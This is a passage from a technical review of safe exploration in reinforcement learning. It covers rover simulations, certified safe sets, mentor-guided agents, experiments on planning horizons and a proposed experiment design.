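Moldovan and Abbeel found the same effect in a simulation that used a map of a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The simulated rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Each explorer had 15,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.999. They measured learning by how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell.

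| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The explorer without a constraint soon got stuck in a crater, even though its discount factor of 0.999 gave it an average horizon of 1,000 steps. It planned with the average model, which can make an uncertain exit look almost certain to open eventually. An explorer with a constraint of 0.98 that also relied on the average model did just as poorly. In this test, the long horizon failed to protect the rover because the model underestimated the chance of getting stuck.

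Caution also limited learning, as the rover learned almost five times as much at δ = 0.70 as at 0.98. All these results come from a single map, though. The safety level δ applies to each plan separately rather than to the whole run, because the agent replans after every step and treats its current state as the new home. If 100 plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of getting through all of them would be 13%.

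Returnability also differs from safety in general. Requiring it would keep the rover out of the crater, but not off the slope that damages its wheels, as long as the rover could still drive back. The requirement may also rule out a harmless one-way move, such as driving down into a second plain that is just as safe as the first.

### Choosing a target, then planning a safe route

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) combines the two approaches. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, chooses the next measurement by a one-step rule, then plans a route to it. SafeMDP starts with a model of where each action leads but not of which states are safe, and it estimates their safety with a Gaussian process.

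The agent may visit a state only if the state is safe and the agent can both reach it and return from it through safe states. The agent judges safety from nearby measurements. For example, if a measured state is at least 3 units above the safety threshold, and safety can change by at most 0.5 units per metre, every state within 6 metres must also be safe.

Like Murali and colleagues' rover, SafeMDP takes the shortest safe path to the most uncertain permitted state that might enlarge the safe set. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe state and eventually certifies everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The SafeMDP paper acknowledges that this choice of target can lead to long journeys between measurements.

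The experiment tested the parts of the algorithm separately on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. Each version ran until it had taken 525 measurements or attempted an unsafe action.

- The full algorithm explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach.
- Without the rule that a measurement must be able to enlarge the safe set, the rover stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.
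- Without the requirement to be able to return, it respected the slope limit but soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action. So did a rover that moved at random.

The rover that got stuck shows that checking one state at a time is not enough, so safety itself can require planning ahead. But SafeMDP plans ahead only to find a way into a state and back out. It does not add up information along the route, so a large total cannot lead it to choose a distant, dangerous region.

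*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE, which, like SageDynX, explores only where the task requires it. GoOSE takes suggestions from any ordinary algorithm, including an unsafe one. If it has already certified the suggested state as safe, the agent goes there. Otherwise, it takes measurements inside the certified set that could help show whether the state is safe, until it can certify the state or rule it out at the chosen accuracy. If it rules the state out, it requests another suggestion.

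GoOSE decides what to learn first by planning a path to the suggested state through states that may still turn out to be safe. It gives priority to uncertain states along promising paths, then takes the most uncertain measurement that could certify the highest-priority state as safe. If every state has equal priority, this method reduces to SafeMDP.

In 800 artificial grid worlds, SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first safe path to a goal. In 64 scenarios on real Martian terrain, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP and had 12.7% of its exploration cost. SEO, a competing method designed to keep exploration cost low, needed 38.4% as many measurements as SafeMDP and had only 0.7% of its exploration cost. However, SEO took more than five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each decision, and it does not guarantee finding a path if one exists.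 GoOSE's advantage comes from aiming at a goal, so these tests do not show that adding up information along a route would help.

Both algorithms still pick the most uncertain measurement from their shortlists. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) proves that the agent can instead measure any safe place whose confidence interval is at least ε wide, and exploration will still end in finite time. The agent can therefore choose targets that suit its route. With ε = 0.5, it could measure a place 5 metres away with an interval of 0.9 instead of travelling 60 metres to one with an interval of 1. The method handles continuous motion, such as that of a car, but assumes known dynamics. Prajapat and colleagues later removed that assumption in the work on learning without resets.

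### Why trying everything is dangerous

All of these methods start from something the agent already knows to be safe. Without this knowledge, an agent may have to choose between surviving and learning the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Optimal here means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a crater counts as optimal if nothing it could do would improve its position.

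In the proof, such an agent can never rule out that trying something again will lead to high reward. Suppose it has tried some course of action 50 times with poor results. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one up to that point but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st try. The agent must become optimal in that environment too, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every later try, so the agent tries every course of action infinitely often.

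Some of those things may be fatal. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It does not depend on a particular discount schedule, so it still applies to an agent with a longer horizon.

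An agent can avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 that can take a reward of 0.5 at every step or try an action that may eventually start to give a reward of 1. At first, trying once has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, another try is worth less than 0.46, so it stops. It may miss a better reward, but it no longer has to take every risk repeatedly.

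### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Information gain determines how often it asks for help, and the probability of asking is

p = Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min{ 1, (η/m) · V(m, k) }

Here m is any positive number of steps, and k runs from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control. It includes information about both the environment and the mentor's policy. The constant η controls how readily the agent asks.

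The formula averages over trajectories of every length m. The weights for each m add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), so single steps get half of the total weight and two-step trajectories get a sixth. Looking back k steps gives the agent a chance of following the mentor for a full m steps, which some discoveries require. If the agent expected to gain 0.5 nats per step from following the mentor at every length, and η were 0.1, it would ask for help 5% of the time.

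Mentee therefore uses trajectory-level information gain to decide when to explore, while the mentor decides where to go. An unfamiliar and dangerous region can make the agent ask for help more often, but the agent has no incentive to enter the region on its own to gain information.

Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that its expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would get from the same position. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but must be someone the designers trust not to do anything catastrophic. The proof does not show that the whole agent is safe, because Mentee may still misjudge a danger while pursuing reward.

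Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that subtracted 30 points per step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents designed to become optimal in every environment. It asked for help on about 6.7% of steps.

The other agents explored until they fell into traps. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, plan several steps ahead to gain the most information, so their failure is direct evidence that such planning does not protect an agent from traps it cannot foresee. However, the test favoured Mentee, because only its mentor knew where the traps were. In practice, the agents could also plan only six steps ahead.

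Plaut and colleagues object to guarantees that compare an agent with its mentor only from the agent's current position. If Mentee fell into a trap while pursuing reward, the mentor would do no better from there, so Mentee would still meet its guarantee. They instead compare the total rewards of agent and mentor when both begin in the same state. Their agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and assumes that what it learned in one state applies to similar ones. They prove that its average shortfall per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero, even when some errors are permanent and the environment never resets.

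The proof requires a mentor who is available whenever the agent asks, but not an initial safe set. The guarantee also improves slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For four numbers, such as the angles and speeds of two joints, that power is 0.9, so halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes 1,024 times as many steps.

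## What experiments show about the planning horizon

When actions move the agent, it usually learns more by planning several steps ahead than by choosing one step at a time. In published experiments, the benefit ranges from almost nothing to a sevenfold cut in model error, depending largely on how hard the informative states are to reach. Few of these experiments vary only the horizon, and none of those described below imposes a safety constraint.

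### A corridor between two clusters

In 2011, Sun and colleagues tested their theory on an environment with 60 states. Two clusters of five states, where actions have random effects, lie at opposite ends of a 50-state corridor, where the agent's two actions move it reliably one way or the other. The agent had to learn all the transition probabilities. Sun and colleagues show one typical run of 4,000 steps for each of four agents:

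- One acted at random.
- A one-step agent took the action with the highest expected information gain.
- A planner added up discounted gains with a frozen model and replanned after every step.
- A Q-learning agent received the information gained at each step as a reward and learned from experience which actions led to high totals.

The planner gained the most information, and its lead was clearest early in the run. The random agent struggled to get through the corridor, and the Q-learning agent never left its first cluster. The one-step agent traveled back and forth between the clusters without planning those trips.

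The agent managed this because the expected information gain from an action falls as the agent repeats it. With the prior that Sun and colleagues used, the first try of an action in a corridor state has an expected gain of 3.12 nats, and the second has 1.72. The agent therefore prefers whichever action it has tried less often in that state, so it cannot keep turning back at the same place. Its speed depends on how it breaks ties. If it always breaks them by going forward, it crosses in about 50 steps. If it always breaks them by turning back, each trip gets only one state further than the last, and it spends about 2,550 steps in the corridor before it can cross.

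The Q-learning agent's failure shows that adding up future gains is not enough. This agent also had a trajectory objective, but it estimated future gains from past ones. Moves along the corridor were so predictable that their reward soon fell almost to zero, and the agent then valued entering the corridor less than moving around inside the cluster.

### Five simulated systems

In 2020, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues ran a more direct test, comparing the two planners described earlier, which looked 10 or 15 steps ahead, with a one-step agent that used the same entropy score and number of data points. The table gives each agent's average prediction error and the share of a chosen region of states it visited.

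| System | Error: one step | Error: whole plan | Error: replanning | Coverage: one step | Coverage: replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 10.5% | 46.4% |
| Two-link robot arm | 11.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 16.4% | 53.2% |
| Cart with double pendulum | 1.92 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 68.2% | 74.8% |
| Unicycle | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 51.9% | 65.6% |
| Half-cheetah | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 67.1% | 69.1% |

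Replanning cut the error by 86% on the pendulum but by only 7% on the cart with a double pendulum. This may be because the one-step agent visited about two thirds of the region on the cart and the half-cheetah without planning ahead, which left less for a planner to add. On the pendulum and the robot arm, the one-step agent stayed near its starting point.

Moving a pendulum far from rest may take several pushes in the right order, but the one-step score does not reward the first push. On four of the five systems, the one-step agent ended with a larger error than a standard test signal that switches the controls in a pseudorandom pattern.

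Another of their methods helps to separate the benefit of reaching an informative state from the benefit of adding up information on the way. It used the one-step rule to pick the most uncertain state and action anywhere, then steered the system there. On the unicycle, its error was 3.1, almost as low as the planners', so most of the improvement there seems to have come from being able to reach the chosen state. On the pendulum and the robot arm, its errors were 5.8 and 6.9, lower than the one-step agent's but well above the planners'. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues point out that a controller based on an inaccurate model may never reach the chosen state.

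The fairest test of the horizon compares the one-step agent with the replanning agent, since both updated their models after every step. However, the replanning agent had far fewer runs, and each system was tested with only two horizons, so we cannot tell from the results whether five steps would have done as well as 15.

Capone and colleagues' planner anticipates what the agent will learn on the way. They illustrated it in the same year with one numerical example, which provides little evidence about how large the benefit is or how often it occurs.

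More recent work suggests that shorter plans are sometimes better. In Reichel and Hirche's 2026 tests on a mass and spring, described earlier, an agent that already had data from around its starting point did best when it shortened its plans in unfamiliar regions.

### A state the agent can leave only once

*Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (Loxley and Sommer, 2025) studies a much simpler environment in which a one-step agent does worse than a random one. The environment has two states and two controls. In state one, control one moves the agent to state two, and control two leaves it where it is. Neither control moves the agent out of state two. The agent starts in state one and has 20 steps to learn the transition probabilities.

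The score was predicted information gain, the amount by which one more observation would be expected to change the agent's estimated probabilities for the next state. It resembles information gain but measures the change in the agent's predictions instead of the change in its beliefs about the environment. Loxley and Sommer compared four strategies:

- The one-step agent chose the control with the highest score in its current state.
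- The free-choice agent also looked one step ahead, but it could jump to any state before acting.
- The planner simulated the rest of the run for each control, assuming one-step choices afterwards, and took the control with the highest total.
- The random agent's results were averages over 200 trials.

The free-choice agent learned the most, followed by the planner, the random agent and the one-step agent. The one-step agent chose control one immediately and lost access to state one. This was an unlucky tie, since both controls started with the same score under Loxley and Sommer's formula, about 0.51 nats. Choosing the other control would hardly have helped, because after one step in state one, the score for staying again would have been only 0.05, and the agent would have left on its second step.

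The planner stayed in state one for six steps and then moved irreversibly to state two. That left 13 steps for the two controls in state two, so the run was divided almost evenly among the three transitions the planner could sample repeatedly. The rover at the edge of the crater also delayed its irreversible move but still made it.

Loxley and Sommer then added 98 states that the agent could not reach from the first two, but measured only what each agent learned about the first two. The planner now learned the most, and the free-choice agent fell behind because it spent most of its 20 steps on the new states. Loxley and Sommer reason that, in many real systems, the dynamics that matter occupy a small part of a large space. This is a fair reason for the measure, but the free-choice agent lost its lead because its learning about the new states was not counted, while its horizon stayed the same.

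They also used each learned model to choose a policy for a task in which leaving state one has a cost of 2, staying there has a cost of 1 per step, and everything else has no cost. Only the planner's model led to the correct choice, with a total cost of 2. The other three models led to a policy of staying there forever, with a discounted cost of 100. The one-step agent had never tried control two in state one, so its model gave that control a high chance of leading elsewhere.

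However, the planner had an important advantage because it drew its simulated futures from the same program that produced the real transitions, and those extra samples did not count towards the 20 steps. An agent with no data cannot distinguish the two controls, so a planner that had to rely on its own model would have had no reason to stay in state one at first. The experiment is therefore better evidence for looking ahead with accurate predictions than for looking ahead in an unfamiliar environment.

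### Imagined futures and past experience

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (July 2025) tested an algorithm called Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration (PTS-BE). It trains a policy on imagined trajectories from a learned model and adds the expected information gain to the reward at every imagined step. The comparison agent received the same bonus, but only for transitions it had already made.

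One test used Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. PTS-BE simulated 10 trajectories of 100 steps at a time. It reached the goal in under 1,000 real steps in 17 of 20 runs with uniform noise and in 18 of 20 with state-dependent noise. The comparison agent never reached the goal with uniform noise.

PTS-BE's success depended on how it scored trajectories as well as on planning ahead. When it used the entropy of its predictions instead of information gain, it succeeded in only 10 runs with uniform noise and 8 with varying noise. The imagined trajectories were just as long, but entropy also rewarded the agent for visiting noisy states.

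In a second set of tests, a point robot searched for a goal in four mazes. Each of the four agents tested used imagined trajectories, the information bonus, both, or neither. Imagined trajectories of 64 steps helped little without the bonus, but the agent with both did best. Its lead was small in the open maze and much larger in the three mazes with walls. As with the simulated systems, planning for information helped more when the agent had to take an indirect route.

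These results do not isolate the effect of the planning horizon. The comparison agent's learning algorithm also maximises a discounted sum of future bonuses, so it was not a one-step agent. PTS-BE also had far more training data, since every planning round supplied 1,000 imagined steps. A cleaner test would compare 10 imagined trajectories of 100 steps with 1,000 of one step, but the trajectory length was fixed within each set of tests.

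### The horizon or the target of learning

An agent that has a particular task may not need to understand its whole environment. Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, built a planner that seeks information only about the best way to do the task. It assumes that the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics, and it works as follows:

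1. Draw 15 possible versions of the dynamics from the GP.
2. Find a nearly optimal trajectory for the task in each version.
3. Score each candidate exploration path by how much its observations would reveal about the optimal trajectory.
4. Follow the start of the path with the highest score, add the data and plan again.

Step 3 looks difficult, because the optimal trajectory is a complicated object with no simple probability distribution. Mehta and colleagues use the fact that mutual information is symmetric. What the observations reveal about the optimal trajectory equals what the optimal trajectory reveals about the observations, so the score is

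H(S′ | D) − (1/15) Σⱼ H(S′ | D, τⱼ)

where S′ is the set of next states that the agent would observe along the path, D is the data so far and τⱼ is the optimal trajectory in version j. Both entropies come from the GP's formulas.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the agent can measure at one of two places. Place A has variance 3, and none of the 15 trajectories goes near it. Place B has variance 1, which would fall to 0.1 if the agent knew the optimal trajectory. Measuring at A gives more information about the dynamics (0.69 nats, compared with 0.35 at B), but only measuring at B gives information about the optimal trajectory (½ ln(2/1.1) = 0.30 nats).

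The experiments covered three standard control tasks and two simulations of a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The table shows the median number of data points each agent needed to solve a task, over five random seeds. All four agents used the same GP model. The free-query agents chose one measurement at a time but could take it at any state, as in sensor placement.

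| Task | Steps planned | Optimal trajectory: planned | Optimal trajectory: free query | Dynamics: planned | Dynamics: free query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 21 | 21 | 36 | 56 |
| Cart-pole | 15 | 131 | 111 | 161 | 121 |
| Plasma pressure | 5 | 46 | 186 | 276 | over 1,000 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 5 | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | over 1,000 |
| Robot arm | 15 | 251 | 251 | over 1,000 | over 1,500 |

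For the planners, changing the target from the dynamics to the optimal trajectory reduced the data needed on every task, by 19% on the cart-pole and 83% on plasma pressure. The horizon stayed the same, so it cannot explain this improvement.

When both agents sought the optimal trajectory, the agent that chose one free query at a time matched the planning agent on the pendulum and the robot arm, and beat it on the cart-pole. It could measure anywhere, so it didn't need to plan a route. The planning agent did better on the two plasma tasks, which is surprising because it had less freedom. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the free-query agent searched less thoroughly, because it only picked the best of a random set of points.

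The experiment shows that the target matters a great deal, but it does not measure how much of the planner's success depends on looking ahead. A one-step agent that seeks the optimal trajectory but has to move through the environment would settle that question, and the experiment does not include one. Success here also means solving the task. The planner's model was the most accurate at the points it used for control but not across the whole space, so a designer who wants a general model would have less reason to choose it.

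Mehta and colleagues also compared scoring a whole path with adding up scores for each step. Scoring the whole path was better on every task when the score measured information about the optimal trajectory. When it measured information about the dynamics, the sum needed less data on the cart-pole task (141 points compared with 161) and the plasma pressure task (131 compared with 276). Double counting seems to have done little harm on those two tasks.

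### What a safety constraint would change

An agent that explores more widely may also get into more danger. On the pendulum, Buisson-Fenet and colleagues' replanning agent covered more than four times as much of the region as the one-step agent. If part of that region had been unsafe, the replanning agent might well have had more violations, despite its better model. One of Mehta and colleagues' tasks involves navigating around hazards. Their planner solved it with 41 data points, while a planner that sought information about the dynamics and one that only pursued reward each needed 101. These counts measure how quickly the agents learned the task, but don't include how often they entered the hazards along the way.

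A constraint also changes which states the agent can reach, and so could shrink or enlarge the benefit of planning. If every permitted state is only a few steps away, the one-step rule may do nearly as well as planning, as it did on the cart with a double pendulum. Planning becomes more valuable if the only safe route to a large unexplored area is long and narrow, because the problem then resembles Sun and colleagues' corridor.

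ISE's problem is closer to the free-query case because ISE chooses controller settings for whole episodes. But a one-step agent may still fail to choose an evaluation that would greatly enlarge the certified set. The free-query experiments did not test this because every point was available from the start.

The best horizon may also be shorter under a safety constraint. Loxley and Sommer's planner could rely on accurate simulations, but a constrained agent has to predict its path with a model it is still learning, and the safety margin it needs usually grows with the length of the plan. If the agent can certify only the first five steps as safe, a 50-step plan is of little use.

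A method that seeks information about the optimal trajectory would also need some changes. If the sampled trajectories ignore the constraint, some may run through a hazard, and the score will then reward measurements near that hazard. Sampling only trajectories that satisfy the constraint avoids this, but the agent also has to learn which trajectories do. It could give separate weight to information about whether a path is safe, which ISE seeks one evaluation at a time.

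### The missing experiment

A direct test would extend the earlier proposal for comparing scores at a fixed horizon. It would vary the discount factor, the exploration score and the safety constraint independently, since the results for SAMBA and ActSafe cannot separate their effects. One possible design is:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Discount on exploration (γ) | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 |
| Exploration score | information gain, leave-one-out score, information about the optimal trajectory |
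| Safety constraint | none, CVaR constraint, certified safe set |

This gives 36 combinations. Adding one agent with no exploration term for each constraint brings the total to 39. At 20 runs each, that makes 780 runs per environment.

As in the test suggested for SAMBA, γ should apply only to the exploration score, so that every agent looks equally far ahead when it predicts task rewards and checks safety.

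Double counting needs similar care, because a frozen model overstates the gain more as γ increases. For information gain, the agent could maximise a discounted sum of marginal gains like those in SUBPO:

E[ Σ γᵗ ( F(z₀, …, zₜ) − F(z₀, …, zₜ₋₁) ) ]

where F is the joint information gain from all the inputs listed and is zero before the first one. With a plan of fixed length, γ = 1 would give the joint gain of the whole path.

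All the agents should begin with the same safe policy and data, take the same number of real steps and update their models equally often. Computing time is harder to equalise. Mehta and colleagues' planner took 22 to 425 seconds per round of planning, depending on the task, and a one-step agent would need far less. The experimenters could give every agent the same time per decision and let the one-step agent use it to compare more actions or run a more accurate model. They should also report the results without a time limit, since a slow-moving robot may have time for the longer calculation.

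The environments should differ in how hard informative states are to reach. One could allow easy movement in every direction, another could join two safe areas by a narrow safe corridor, and a third could contain an informative hazard that the agent can enter but not leave. If reachability explains the earlier results, changing γ should have little effect on learning in the first environment and a large effect in the second.

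The experimenters would need to measure three outcomes in the same way for every agent:

- **Information gained:** the fall in uncertainty about a fixed set of safe states, together with the model's error on those states. An agent's own exploration score would not be a fair measure, because the scores reward different things.
- **Violations:** the number of unsafe steps during learning, the share of episodes with at least one, and the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes.
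- **Size of the safe region:** the share of truly safe states that one common certification rule would accept, given each agent's data. The experimenters can apply this rule afterwards even to agents that explored without a certified set.

Comparing rare violation rates takes many episodes. Each version needs about 430 independent episodes for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% violation rate from a 10% rate at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty runs of 25 episodes would supply 500, but episodes within a run are not fully independent because they share a model, so more runs would be better.

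Without a constraint, an agent that seeks information gain should enter a distant hazard more often as γ increases, like the rover that crossed familiar ground to reach the slope. With a certified safe set and a well-calibrated model, violations should stay rare at every γ, and γ should affect only how fast the agent learns and how far the safe region grows. If violations still increased with γ, the experimenters should first check the model's confidence bounds, since longer plans would take the agent to more places where those bounds might be wrong.
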